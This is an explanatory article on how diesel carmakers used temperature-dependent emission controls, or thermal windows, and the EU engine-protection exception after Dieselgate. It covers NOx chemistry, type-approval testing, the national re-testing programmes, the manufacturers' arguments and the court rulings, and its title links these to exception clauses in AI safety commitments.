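# Engine-protection exemptions and thermal windows in diesel cars after Dieselgate, and what they show about exception clauses in AI safety commitments

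## How diesel emission controls, the approval test and the engine-protection exception work

A defeat device, in European Union law, is a part of a car's design, usually software, that senses driving conditions and weakens the emission controls in normal use. EU legislators first banned such devices in 1998. They kept the ban in *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007), which covers most of the diesel cars later disputed in court. They also kept an exception for devices needed to protect the engine. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting software that recognised the official emissions test and kept emissions low only during the test, in what became known as Dieselgate. It then emerged that many other manufacturers weakened their diesel cars' emission controls at ordinary outdoor temperatures and relied on the engine-protection exception to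 justify it. Courts have since disagreed about how far the ban and the exception reach. The dispute is also relevant to AI developers' published safety commitments, which contain exception clauses too.

### Why diesels form NOx, and three ways to control it

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite fuel without a spark. Air is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, and at high temperature and pressure some of the nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). These gases harm human health directly and help form ozone and fine particles. Diesels normally run with more air than they need to burn the fuel. Hot combustion with plenty of oxygen burns the fuel thoroughly and leaves less soot and carbon monoxide, but it makes more NOx. Cooler combustion with less oxygen makes less NOx but more soot and carbon monoxide, so engineers have to compromise.

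Three technologies for controlling NOx matter here. Cockerill (2026) described them at length in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a High Court of England and Wales judgment on the first legal issues in claims by about 1.6 million diesel owners.

Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) prevents some NOx from forming by feeding part of the exhaust back into the engine's air intake through a valve. Exhaust contains little oxygen and absorbs heat, so the fuel burns cooler. The EGR rate is the share of recirculated exhaust in the gas entering the cylinder. A higher rate means less NOx, but generally also more soot and higher fuel consumption. The soot fills the car's particulate filter faster, and the engine has to burn it off at high temperature, which briefly raises NOx again. Soot and sticky residues can also build up in the EGR valve and cooler. Manufacturers base their engine-protection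 argument on these deposits.

A lean NOx trap treats exhaust after it leaves the engine. Its catalyst stores NOx until it is full, which takes 30 to 300 seconds. To purge it, the engine switches for 2 to 10 seconds to a mixture with extra fuel, according to *How They Did It*, an analysis of engine software by Contag, Li and other computer scientists in Germany and California. The by-products of that rich mixture turn the stored NOx into harmless nitrogen. Each purge increases fuel use and works only when the catalyst is hot and the driver's demand on the engine is fairly steady. Cockerill noted that an interrupted purge can release more NOx than a car with no trap would have emitted.

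Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) can do better than either, converting over 90% of the NOx that reaches it under good conditions. The car sprays AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, into the hot exhaust, where it breaks down into ammonia. On the surface of a catalyst, the ammonia reacts with NOx to form nitrogen and water. The catalyst typically has to be above 180°C and works best at around 350°C. Too much AdBlue sends toxic, unreacted ammonia out of the tailpipe. Manufacturers also wanted the AdBlue tank to last from one service to the next so that owners would not have to refill it. They could fit a bigger tank, use more EGR so that less NOx reached the catalyst, or inject less AdBlue and let more NOx through.

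### A temperature threshold is a calibration choice

The engine control unit, a small computer, continually adjusts all of these controls. It reads sensors for temperature, speed, air flow and much else, and sets the EGR valve, the fuel injectors and the AdBlue dose accordingly. Its program consists of software, which does the calculations, and a calibration, which is the set of values used in them. A modern car has tens of thousands of these values. In the cars that Contag and colleagues studied, the supplier Bosch wrote the software and each carmaker set the values for its own models. The researchers found no sign that carmakers had written any of the code.

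If a car's EGR fades out below a certain temperature, an engineer entered that temperature in a table. Chemistry limits the choice (AdBlue does not break down properly in a cold exhaust, for instance), but it seldom determines an exact outside air temperature. Cockerill treated the temperature at which a control would be "de-rated or switched off" as one of the choices that defined the devices in dispute.

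A thermal window is the range of temperatures in which the emission controls work fully. Volkswagen's update to replace its test-recognising software included one. At 15°C the updated cars used the full EGR rate, between 11°C and −9°C they used 85% of it, and below −9°C they used none. These steps are calibration settings, and Volkswagen could have set them at other temperatures.

### Type approval and the 20-minute test

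A manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car model in the EU. An authority in one member state checks the model against the rules, and its approval is valid across the EU. Germany's authority is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA). The manufacturer issues a certificate with each car stating that the car matches the approved type. A single emissions approval can cover a family of models that share an engine and its controls.

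The emissions test for the cars in dispute was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A driver in a laboratory follows a prescribed speed trace while the car's wheels turn on rollers. The trace has four identical urban phases at up to 50 km/h, followed by a 400-second section that briefly reaches 120 km/h. The test takes 1,180 seconds (just under 20 minutes) and covers 11 km.

During the NEDC test, the air in the test room must be between 20°C and 30°C. Before the test, the car stands for at least six hours in a room within that range, until its oil and coolant are within two degrees of the air temperature. An NEDC "cold start" is therefore a start at 18°C or warmer. The regulation also includes a cold test at −7°C, but that test sets limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, not NOx.

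The laboratory collects the exhaust, averages the pollutants over the distance and adjusts the result for filter cleaning and for wear over the car's life. For a diesel passenger car the European Union set these NOx limits:

| Standard | NOx limit | New models from | All new cars from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 | 180 mg/km | September 2009 | January 2011 |
| Euro 6 | 80 mg/km | September 2014 | September 2015 |

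Over 11 km that comes to about 2 grams of NOx for the entire test under Euro 5 and 0.9 grams under Euro 6.

Legislators knew that the test represented real driving poorly. While they were drafting the original ban in the 1990s, a European Parliament committee called the test's room-temperature preparation "unrealistic in everyday life" and predicted that manufacturers would design their cars to suit it. The 2007 regulation required the Commission to keep the NEDC under review because emissions on the road might not match those in the laboratory.

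The emission limits apply only in the approval test. In the High Court, the manufacturers accepted this, the owners accepted it with a reservation, and Cockerill held that it was correct. A Euro 5 car that emits 600 mg/km on the road on a cold morning has not, for that reason alone, broken the 180 mg/km limit. Manufacturers do have general duties that cover road use. Article 4(2) requires that emissions be "effectively limited" under normal conditions of use, and Article 5(1) requires that cars be built to comply in normal use. But the ban on defeat devices is the rule that specifically targets cars that meet the limits in the laboratory and emit far more on the road.

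### The wording of the ban

The definition is American in origin. The plea agreement that Volkswagen later signed with the US Justice Department sets out the US wording, and long stretches of it match the EU text. Cockerill split the EU version, Article 3(10), into six elements:

1. The device is "any element of design". The Court of Justice of the European Union has confirmed that this includes software.
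2. It senses something: temperature (the first item on the list), vehicle speed, engine speed, gear, manifold vacuum "or any other parameter".
3. It does so "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" a control. Turning a control down is enough, and the device need not switch it off.
4. The control can be "any part of the emission control system", such as the EGR valve or the AdBlue injector.
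5. The device "reduces the effectiveness" of that system. The article does not specify what to compare it with, and lawyers have argued over that at length.
6. The reduction happens in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use", or normal use for short.

Article 5(2) prohibits defeat devices, with three exceptions. Exception (a), the engine-protection exception, lets a manufacturer use a defeat device if it can justify "the need for the device" to protect the engine from "damage or accident" and to keep the car safe to drive. The American provision it was based on referred to protecting the vehicle, not the engine, and did not mention safe operation. Exception (b) covers devices that operate only as needed to start the engine. Exception (c) covers conditions that the official test procedures already substantially include.

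Much of the dispute over thermal windows is about the meaning of two phrases in these articles. One is "normal use", which helps to decide whether a device falls under the ban. Most Europeans would consider 8°C a normal temperature for driving, and the owners in the High Court argued that between −15°C and 40°C, controls should work much as they do in the test. If normal use is that broad, many calibrations count as defeat devices unless something else in the definition excludes them, and their makers have to rely on an exception.

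The other is "need", which helps determine whether the exception is available. A manufacturer might mean that the car as built needs the device, because running full EGR in the cold would clog its valve and cooler. A critic can reply that the manufacturer chose those parts, and that with better ones, or with SCR, the car could have done without the device. The word also doesn't specify how serious the damage must be, or whether gradual wear counts as well as sudden failure. The Court of Justice later interpreted the exception strictly, while the High Court concentrated on the ban itself.

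### Volkswagen's software and a thermal window compared

Volkswagen's EA189 diesel engine had two modes. During the test, it ran in a mode with a high EGR rate. On the road, it switched to a mode with a lower EGR rate, which produced much more NOx and would have failed the test.

Contag and colleagues worked out how the switch operated by examining Volkswagen firmware and Bosch's technical documents. The software used a variable innocuously named "acoustic condition" to record whether the car appeared to be undergoing a test. When the engine started, the software set this variable to test mode if a few readings were within limits so wide that almost any start would meet them (coolant anywhere from −50°C to 140°C). It then tracked the distance travelled against the time elapsed. Later versions compared that record with up to seven pairs of curves, which marked the upper and lower bounds of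 test profiles. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the variable changed and the engine switched to a second set of calibration values. On an ordinary trip, this usually happened within seconds.

Full emission controls came on only during the test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, the Justice Department reported.

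A thermal window has no stopwatch and no stored test profile. It responds to temperature, whether or not a test is running. Take an imagined Euro 5 car whose controls work fully above 15°C. In the laboratory at 22°C it emits, say, 160 mg/km of NOx and passes. Its owner drives it on a June afternoon, also at 22°C, and the controls work just as they did in the laboratory. On a November morning it is 8°C. The software halves the EGR rate, and NOx climbs to perhaps 450 mg/km. Now give the same car a test-recognition device like Volkswagen's instead:

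| Situation | Controls with a thermal window | Controls with a test-recognition device |
|---|---|---|
| Official test at 22°C | Full | Full |
| Road at 22°C | Full | Reduced |
| Road at 8°C | Reduced | Reduced |
| Test trace driven in a laboratory chilled to 8°C | Reduced | Full |

The official test cannot tell the two designs apart. A warm road or a cold laboratory can.

The contrast weakens as the window narrows. Some Volkswagen cars had full EGR only between 15°C and 33°C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. Cockerill described these limits as together offering a proxy for the NEDC. A window that closely matches laboratory conditions can have much of the effect of a test-recognition device without detecting a test.

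On the November morning, the imagined car's software responds to the 8°C temperature by turning down EGR, and NOx rises. On a literal reading of Article 3(10), that makes the software a defeat device if 8°C counts as normal use, and the manufacturer must then show that the engine needed the protection. In the first English case over the EA189 engine, nobody suggested that the test-recognition software could meet that condition, but makers of cars with thermal windows said that their software did.

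## What testing after 2015 found across manufacturers

Within a year of the Volkswagen disclosures, Germany, the United Kingdom and France had each re-tested dozens of diesel cars. Most of the cars, including many from other manufacturers, emitted several times the NOx limit outside the laboratory. When investigators asked why, many manufacturers said their software reduced EGR in cool weather. Outside the Volkswagen Group, high emissions were much more common than official findings of an unlawful device.

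High emissions on the road can result from a thermal window, a heavy load or a faulty part. Neither a high reading nor a thermal window is enough by itself to show that a car has an unlawful device.

### The German, British and French programmes

On 24 September 2015, within a week of the EPA's accusation, the German transport ministry told the KBA to look at other manufacturers as well as Volkswagen. Between October and February the KBA made 56 measurements on 53 Euro 5 and Euro 6 models. It used the NEDC, variations on it, and a trial version of the EU's planned road test, according to *Prüfkompetenzen des Kraftfahrt-Bundesamts im Zusammenhang mit Kraftfahrzeugemissionen* (2016), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. The KBA had not originally planned a cold run because it did not yet know about temperature-dependent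 controls, but it added a test at 10°C after early results hinted at them, according to the federal government's answers to questions from Green members of parliament (Bundesregierung, *Fragen zum Bericht der Untersuchungskommission „Volkswagen“*, 2016).

The British Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016) covered 37 popular models, 18 Euro 5 and 19 Euro 6. The cars came from hire fleets so that manufacturers could not prepare them. Each car first ran the standard NEDC from a cold start, at 20–30°C. It then repeated the test with a warm engine, twice in a row, and with the fast section at the beginning. Next, drivers followed the same speed trace from a screen on a test track, with portable measuring equipment on board. Finally, they drove for about an hour and a half in normal traffic.

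| Average NOx in the British tests | Euro 5 cars | Euro 6 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the approval test | 180 mg/km | 80 mg/km |
| Laboratory NEDC, cold start | All within the limit (with 5% tolerance) | 41 mg/km |
| Laboratory NEDC, warm engine | About 218 mg/km | 78 mg/km |
| Same trace on a track, warm engine | Over 5 times the warm laboratory result | About 4.5 times the warm laboratory result |
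| Public road | 1,135 mg/km | 500 mg/km |

On the road, the Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars both averaged more than six times the limit. Individual Euro 5 cars ranged from about three to about ten times the limit, and Euro 6 cars from under two to more than twelve times.

For the Euro 5 cars, nearly all of the increase had already appeared on the track, where drivers followed the same speed trace as in the laboratory, so traffic and hard acceleration can't explain much of it. The extra 220 kg of equipment and passenger can't either, since it added 10% at most according to the department's modelling. Temperature looked more important, as cars that ran on colder days tended to emit more.

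France tested the most cars. Its environment minister, Ségolène Royal, set up the Commission indépendante, whose *Contrôle des émissions de polluants atmosphériques et de CO2* (2016) covers 85 diesels and one petrol car. The test laboratory, UTAC, tried to evade any software that might detect the official test. It ran the NEDC on rollers with small changes, such as a different bonnet position, all four wheels turning and a moment in reverse gear. It ran the test again with a warm engine and an altered urban section, to see whether NOx changed in the unchanged fast section. Then it drove the NEDC trace on a track, at air temperatures between 0°C and 21°C.

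The commission set a lenient threshold for the track test, counting a result as anomalous only above five times the limit. It chose that threshold because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had found an average gap of 7.1 times between indoor and outdoor tests of Euro 6 cars. Even so, 28 of the 85 diesels exceeded the threshold. A Euro 6 BMW 116d passed at 4.7 times the limit, but a BMW 116d later emitted 6.2 times the limit on a public road at 16°C. Seven Euro 6 models took that road test, at temperatures from 10°C to 31°C, and emitted 0.7 to 8 times the limit.

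The German commission of inquiry sorted most of the models into two groups. According to the German federal government, about 2.62 million cars on German roads belonged to these groups or had similar emission controls. About 2.06 million of them, or 79%, emitted more than 2.1 times the limit, the maximum the EU planned to allow for new models in its new road test from 2017. The government added that these older cars did not have to meet the new standard.

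The European Parliament's *Conclusions of the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) similarly reported that most diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, and that the gap was not confined to Volkswagens with test-recognition devices.

### What each kind of test can show about the cause

Changing the order of the test's sections exposes software that recognises the test. The Department for Transport tried this on a Skoda that had Volkswagen's test-recognition software. NOx stayed low in the standard order and rose sharply when the fast section came first. No car from outside the Volkswagen Group did this, and by 22 April 2016 the KBA had not found another device of Volkswagen's type either. This is decent evidence that few other manufacturers used similar software. It doesn't show whether they used thermal windows, because a warm laboratory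 does not trigger them.

A warm-engine test is harder to interpret. In the French programme, a Euro 5 Jeep Cherokee emitted 126 mg/km in the fast section after a near-standard start, and 1,392 mg/km in the same section with a warm engine and an altered urban section. Both runs took place indoors, so cold weather was not the cause. Fiat Chrysler, which made the car, told the Commission indépendante that its software reduced EGR when the engine was warm, especially at low average speeds, to prevent clogging. But a device that recognised the test could have produced the same results. The commission had not examined any engine software and said it could not say definitively whether the cars contained cheating software.

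The KBA's run at 10°C isolates the effect of temperature better than any outdoor test, because the car follows the same speed trace on the same rollers as in the warmer run. If NOx rises sharply, the cold is probably the cause, either because the calibration responds to it or because it directly affects the engine and catalysts. But a car that phases out its emission controls at 5°C would pass, and German winters are often colder than 10°C.

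On a track, wind, the tyres' rolling resistance and the load on the engine change along with the temperature. Comparing similar cars helps separate their effects. The French commission tested two Euro 5 Renault Clios with the same engine. One emitted 1,090 mg/km at 8–10.5°C and the other 392 mg/km at 14.5–17°C, the pattern a thermal window would produce.

Results from two Peugeots show how such comparisons can mislead. A 3008 emitted 185 mg/km at 6–9°C, while a 5008, which its maker PSA called a sister car, emitted 589 mg/km at 5–8°C. Temperature can't explain the difference. PSA couldn't explain it either, and said that a 5008 it had measured showed no such excess. The tested 5008 may have had a fault.

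Another pair of cars suggests that high emissions were not inevitable in cold weather. A Mazda 6 and an Alfa Romeo Giulietta both had 175-horsepower Euro 6 diesels that relied on EGR alone to control NOx. At temperatures between 7°C and 10.5°C, the Mazda emitted 81 mg/km and the Alfa Romeo 766 mg/km. The commission considered engine design and calibration a major reason for such differences between cars with the same technology.

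Road tests are the best measure of what a car emits, but they make it hard to tell why, because speed, traffic, hills and weather all vary at once. The Department for Transport warned readers not to rank individual cars by its road results.

Engine software can reveal the thresholds that these measurements lack. The KBA later added software analysis to its methods, according to the Bundesregierung's *Vorgehensweise der Untersuchungskommission bei Abschalteinrichtungen*. A hearing transcript from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, mentions that Felix Domke, one of Contag's co-authors, was hired to read out software from Opel cars. An analyst with the firmware can establish that EGR falls at 17°C and by how much, but determining whether full EGR would have damaged the engine requires durability tests.

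### Temperature thresholds by manufacturer

Before the British tests began, every manufacturer outside the Volkswagen Group that held a UK emissions approval assured the approval authority that it had not used prohibited defeat devices. Manufacturers then told the Department for Transport that their NOx controls were less effective at lower temperatures. They presumably saw no contradiction because they believed the engine-protection exception covered these controls. The department concluded that Euro 5 cars and the latest Euro 6 cars had temperature-dependent EGR, but it did not give the temperature thresholds in its report.

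Germany's KBA called in 13 manufacturers or groups over high readings, and the French commission heard 11. Most of those 11 lacked some of the information the commission wanted and promised to send it later, but rarely did. Volkswagen sent the commission's members a letter beforehand to remind them of the law. The French hearings still produced most of the figures below.

| Manufacturer | What it declared, or what investigators found | Source |
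|---|---|---|
| Nissan (Qashqai 1.6, Navara) | EGR reduced when intake air is below 17°C | Company, to the Commission indépendante |
| PSA (Peugeot, Citroën) | EGR in use from −10°C or −12°C up to 55°C, sometimes at a reduced rate | Company, to the Commission indépendante |
| Toyota (Auris 1.4) | Controls active from 0°C to 40°C, at up to 2,500 metres | Company, to the Commission indépendante |
| Opel (Zafira) | EGR reduced in cold outside air; no figure | Company, to the Commission indépendante |
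| Renault | EGR limited according to intake temperature; no figure | Company, to the Commission indépendante |
| Fiat Chrysler (Jeep Cherokee) | EGR reduced when intake air is cold; no figure | Company, to the Commission indépendante |
| Mercedes-Benz | EGR limited at certain temperature thresholds; no figure | Company, to the Commission indépendante |
| Volkswagen (some cars) | Full EGR only from 15°C to 33°C and below 1,000 metres | Court judgment by Cockerill |

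These numbers are not directly comparable. Nissan gave the temperature of the air entering the engine, and PSA gave the temperature at the air-filter housing. Either can be warmer than the air outside, so a 17°C threshold at the intake may correspond to a somewhat cooler day. Still, the average outdoor temperature in the UK is about 9°C, so a Nissan with this calibration would probably run with reduced EGR there for much of the year.

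A car with a wide thermal window can still have high emissions. PSA's range covers almost any European weather, yet one of its Euro 5 cars, a Citroën C5, emitted 868 mg/km on the track at about 5°C. PSA had said only that EGR remained in use across the range, which would be true even if the cars used only a small amount. Toyota's figures were for the Auris. The Euro 5 Toyota Yaris emitted 782 mg/km at 5–11°C, more than four times the limit, but the commission did not count this as an anomaly because its threshold was lenient.

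An admitted thermal window does not always explain all of a car's excess emissions. The Nissan Qashqai emitted nearly nine times the NOx limit on the track at about 9°C, which Nissan attributed to reduced EGR in the cold. But the car had also emitted nearly three times the limit in the laboratory, which Nissan attributed to a lean NOx trap that had not emptied properly during the unusual preparation for the test.

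Opel's answer may best explain how thermal windows came about. The company said its engineers had considered driving patterns other than the NEDC when tuning emissions, but until then had kept the air temperature at 20°C.

### Controls that depend on time, speed, load or altitude

Contag and colleagues found a timer in the firmware of the Fiat 500X. The software purged the lean NOx trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, when the NEDC would be over. Setting such a timer requires knowing only how long the test lasts. Most of the checks that investigators used to look for test recognition would also fail to detect it, since a reversed NEDC takes as long as a normal one.

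The Fiat 500X emitted 1,354 mg/km on the track at 5–9°C, which was 17 times the limit and the highest track result of any Euro 6 car the French commission tested. The timer may not be the reason, because the track run followed the same 20-minute trace as the roller test, and the timer would have made a difference only if the engine had already been running for some time. The car also emitted three times the limit on the rollers.

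Several manufacturers described limits tied to how the car was being driven:

- Ford said its C-Max left the range in which EGR worked best when the engine had to work harder, as it did on the track. It gave several reasons for that range, including soot in the particulate filter and heat damage to components.
- Renault said its software allowed the lean NOx trap to purge only within narrow ranges of speed and acceleration, which some drivers rarely met. It planned to widen them.
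- Toyota's altitude limit of 2,500 metres would affect few journeys in Europe. Volkswagen's limit of 1,000 metres would affect many more, particularly in the Alps.

Renault also reported that in July 2015 it had found a calibration bug in the routine that cleans sulphur out of the trap on one of its Euro 6 engines. Some cars with that engine failed even the standard laboratory test, and Renault prepared a recall of more than 15,000 cars. Their high emissions were unintentional, but a tailpipe measurement could not have shown whether the cause was accidental or deliberate.

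The later English litigation suggests how varied these controls were. The owners alleged about 40 devices, Cockerill noted, including reductions at high torque or speed, the timing of trap purges and the dosing of AdBlue. They described about seven as test-recognition devices, but did not allege that any was the same as Volkswagen's. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe published an expert report on Daimler software that lists, among other devices, an EGR control linked to the engine's temperature at start-up. In the expert's opinion, these devices are illegal.

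### What the authorities concluded about legality

The French commission reported "systematic" use of defeat devices as the 2007 regulation defines them, including devices that an exception might permit. It had found no illegal device but could not rule one out. It also considered it unproven that the risks to engines justified the devices at the temperatures the manufacturers had given. In early 2017, Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into suspected aggravated deception by Renault and PSA, according to the campaign group Réseau Action Climat (2018).

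The German commission considered the high NOx emissions from 22 of its 53 models insufficiently explained, according to German Economy Online's *KBA report to exhaust scandal* (2016), a repost of a German newspaper article. The article reported that about 630,000 cars in Europe would be recalled and refitted. The government described such refits as voluntary, so they should not be counted as rulings that the original software was illegal.

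Members of parliament asked the German government whether tests since April had proved an unlawful device in any further car. The government replied that a test on 12 May had established a defeat device in the Fiat 500X, and that it had called on the authority that approved the car to act. In the same reply, it listed a Renault Espace as having a thermal window, but said only that it had informed the manufacturer and the approval authority. So in mid-2016 German officials still distinguished between a thermal window and a device they would call unlawful.

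The British government looked for software like Volkswagen's in other manufacturers' cars and did not find it. It did not rule on whether any manufacturer's thermal window qualified for the engine-protection exception.

### How much extra NOx this meant

At the British average of 1,135 mg/km, a Euro 5 diesel driven 15,000 km a year emits about 14 kg more NOx than it would at the limit. For a Euro 6 car at the average of 500 mg/km, the excess is about 6 kg. If the 2.06 million German cars above 2.1 times the limit covered the same distance and emitted at these rates, their combined excess would be roughly 13,000 to 29,000 tonnes a year. This estimate is crude because it applies the results of a few dozen British cars to a different fleet and leaves out every German diesel outside the two groups.

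Much of that gas comes out at street level. According to the Department for Transport, transport accounted for an average of 80% of roadside nitrogen oxides in the parts of the UK where nitrogen dioxide exceeded legal limits, and diesel vehicles were the largest source in the areas of greatest concern.

How much illness this caused is more disputed. The governing parties' majority on a German parliamentary inquiry wrote in 2017 that nobody could prove a link between deaths and exposure to nitrogen oxides. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorfer Uni* reported that researchers at Düsseldorf's university objected, citing numerous population studies that had found harm from nitrogen dioxide, independently of fine particles, at annual averages of 20 micrograms per cubic metre (half the EU's legal limit at the time) or lower. The researchers' argument is stronger, because population studies can detect a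 higher rate of illness or death among people who breathe more exhaust gas, even though they can't identify which individuals died because of it.

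## The manufacturers' case for temperature-dependent controls

Manufacturers argued that full EGR in cold air can damage an engine and endanger the people in the car, and that EU law allows software that prevents this. Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, called thermal windows "technically necessary", common across the industry and unrelated to any deception in its statement *So-called "thermal window"* (2021).

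### How recirculated exhaust can foul an engine

Besides soot, diesel exhaust contains unburnt fuel, oil residues, water vapour and traces of sulphuric acid. Most of the vapours stay gaseous while the exhaust is hot. EGR systems often cool the exhaust because cooler gas is denser and reduces NOx further. On a cold day, the metal parts and incoming air are colder too.

Cockerill took a summary of what can happen next from a text the manufacturers had drafted. The owners had not agreed to the text, and she adopted it only as a list of known risks, leaving their severity for later. The process goes roughly like this:

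1. Unburnt fuel and acids condense on cool surfaces and form a sticky layer.
2. Soot particles drift from the hot gas towards the colder metal and lodge in that layer. Oil residues can also harden into a varnish. Deposits build up in the EGR valve, the cooler and the intake passages.
3. The valve responds more slowly to the engine computer, and may stick in one position.
4. If the valve sticks open, exhaust keeps entering the engine when it needs fresh air. The car may hesitate, jerk or stall. The cooler can overheat or fail, and the particulate filter can develop serious faults.

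In court, the manufacturers said that deposits in the engine could, at worst, cause sudden loss of power, uncontrolled acceleration and fire. A driver who loses power while overtaking is in danger at once, even if the deposits took years to form. The manufacturers' safety argument depends heavily on the claim that slow fouling can cause sudden failure.

Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) valves do develop faults. A Mercedes-Benz workshop bulletin, *EGR Valve Diagnosis & Cleaning (and EGR Cooler Cleaning)* (2026), covers Sprinter vans whose engines jolt or buck at 1,700 to 1,900 revolutions per minute, or whose computers have stored EGR valve faults. But if mechanics can clean the valve and the cooler, a critic can argue that the problem is a matter of maintenance.

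Cars that recirculate exhaust from after the particulate filter have a different cold-weather problem. The Mercedes, Ford and Peugeot-Citroën cars examined in the High Court recirculated exhaust from close to the engine, before the filter, while the Renault and Nissan cars had a second circuit that took it from after the filter. This filtered gas is much cleaner, so it leaves less soot, but it is also cooler. In cold conditions its moisture can condense and freeze, and water entering the engine can damage parts.

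### The trade-off between NOx, soot and fuel use

The manufacturers also argued that engineers cannot turn EGR up to the maximum, because lowering NOx this way produces more soot and uses more fuel. "Nature is not generous in all aspects," a witness named Chappelle told the High Court. As soot collects in the particulate filter, it restricts the exhaust, which raises fuel use further. Burning the soot off also takes fuel and makes the engine noisier.

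From 2009 the EU also set legal targets for the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. A calibration that reduced NOx could make those targets harder to meet if it increased fuel consumption, because burning more fuel emits more carbon dioxide.

Renault argued that a device "reduces the effectiveness" of the emission control system only if the system works less well overall, counting soot and other pollutants along with NOx. Its barrister compared judging a car by NOx alone to calling an anaesthetic a success because the patient fell asleep, even though she then couldn't walk for three weeks. Cockerill saw the argument's appeal but rejected it, because the EU sets limits for individual pollutants and nobody could police such a broad judgement. The owners also pointed out that there was no evidence that Renault had weighed the pollutants against each other in this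 way when it designed the cars.

The manufacturers also argued that less EGR does not always mean more NOx. When an engine is working hard, its exhaust contains less oxygen, so a smaller share of recirculated gas can have the same effect. Cockerill accepted this argument, which is a good answer to some complaints about EGR at high load but does little to explain a reduction triggered by cool weather alone.

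The trade-off gives engineers a good reason not to use maximum EGR in all conditions, but it only partly supports the engine-protection exception. The exception covers damage, which extra soot can lead to, but does not mention fuel economy or noise. The owners alleged that Mercedes had reduced EGR on the road largely to save fuel and make its cars quieter and sportier.

### Does damage have to be sudden?

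The exception covers protection against "damage or accident", without qualifying the word "damage". In April 2020, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston gave the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion on its first diesel case, before the court ruled. She concluded that only an immediate risk of damage that made driving dangerous could justify a defeat device. In her view, wear and clogging did not count, because they are predictable and regular maintenance can deal with them.

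Beck (2020), in *Advocate General Sharpston's opinion on the lawfulness of 'defeat devices'*, called this reading "highly questionable". Legislators wrote "damage or accident", and "or" normally separates alternatives. An accident is sudden, but damage, meaning physical harm that makes a thing less valuable or useful, can build up over a long time. Beck argued that Sharpston had wrongly read the suddenness of an accident into the meaning of damage. She had also relied on the regulation's aim of cutting emissions without considering its seventh recital, which calls for attention to manufacturers' competitiveness and costs.

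Beck was a doctoral candidate at the University of Freiburg and a research assistant at Posser Spieth Wolfers & Partners, a law firm involved in the diesel litigation. The article disclosed this, adding that the author did no client work and was writing in a personal capacity.

A reader replied below the article that Sharpston had defined the two words separately. The French version of the regulation uses *dégât*, which she took to mean damage that generally has a violent or sudden cause. The reader added that EU courts read exceptions narrowly, and that the regulation was meant to make the air cleaner, not to make carmakers more competitive.

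In the High Court, the manufacturers later answered the point about French. They said Sharpston had taken her definition from one dictionary, *Le Petit Robert*, and that other language versions suggested a wider meaning. The German government had also told the Court of Justice that neither the English nor the German word was limited to sudden events. The manufacturers added that if damage had to be sudden, the word "damage" would merely duplicate "accident". Cockerill found their points "very well made", but a 2020 Court of Justice ruling bound her to the stricter reading.

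On the wording alone, the manufacturers have the better argument for counting gradual wear as damage, since most English speakers would call a rusted exhaust pipe damaged. But every engine wears, and almost any reduction in EGR leaves fewer deposits, so under this reading little besides the word "need" would limit the exception.

Ford also addressed "need", arguing that there is nearly always some theoretical alternative and that a device can be needed when the alternatives are unreasonable, such as a fix that prevents the damage but requires a weekly visit to the garage. Development times also limited the options. Nissan had fixed the main design decisions for one Euro 5 model by the end of 2008, although the car received type approval in 2013 and was still available in 2017. When legislators were preparing the Euro 5 limit, a European Parliament document described NOx after-treatment for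 light vehicles as still under test. Engineers who later chose a temperature threshold often had only EGR to work with.

### Could legislators have meant to ban almost every diesel?

The numerical NOx limits apply only in the official test. Mercedes therefore argued that it was "nonsensical" to call a function a defeat device if it did not affect whether the car met them. Several manufacturers proposed switching the function off and repeating the NEDC. If the car still passed, they would conclude that it had no defeat device. But the laboratory is too warm to trigger a thermal window, so a car with one would pass this check however much NOx it emitted in cold weather.

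The manufacturers' argument about the consequences of a broad ban is more persuasive. The owners argued in the High Court that software was illegal even if it reduced EGR by only a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, at −10°C. Cockerill observed that this would outlaw all or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels from every manufacturer.

The manufacturers said legislators could not have intended the 2007 regulation to require cars to perform on the road at −15°C much as they did in the laboratory. The EU wanted people to keep buying diesels, which used less fuel than petrol cars, and legislators had worried that higher prices would push buyers towards petrol or older second-hand cars. They planned to tighten emission rules in stages. Even when the EU brought in its road test in 2017, it initially let new models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The German commission of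 inquiry had also complained that unclear rules on defeat devices "cause legal uncertainties among manufacturers".

This is a strong objection to the owners' broadest claim, but a weaker defence of a car that halves its EGR at 12°C, because a court could ban that without banning a tiny adjustment at −10°C. The practice also isn't lawful just because many companies followed it. Their engines might all have needed protection, or the companies might all have expected to get away with the same saving.

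Daimler's court victories similarly do not show that its thermal windows were legal. In January 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a thermal window did not by itself entitle a Mercedes buyer to damages for unconscionable conduct. Daimler's *So-called thermal windows* (2021) welcomed the decision and reported that the company had won about 95% of its cases in the lower German courts. The federal court distinguished the Mercedes software from Volkswagen's because the Mercedes software did not detect whether the car was on a test stand. That is a good reason not to treat the two companies' conduct as equally dishonest, but a company can fit a prohibited device in good faith.

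### Volkswagen's response to the 2022 rulings

On 14 July 2022, in three cases from Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that the thermal window in Volkswagen's replacement software was in principle a defeat device. It also held that even a device that prevented serious danger would be illegal if it operated for most of the year in normal driving. Volkswagen said the ruling confirmed its legal position and that its thermal windows "remain permissible" (Abnett and Waldersee, 2022).

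Volkswagen said its thermal windows guarded against "immediate risks to the engine in the form of damage or accident", and that these risks were serious enough to create "a specific hazard" on the road. This wording closely matches the conditions the court had just set, but the quoted statement included no engineering evidence that the cars met them.

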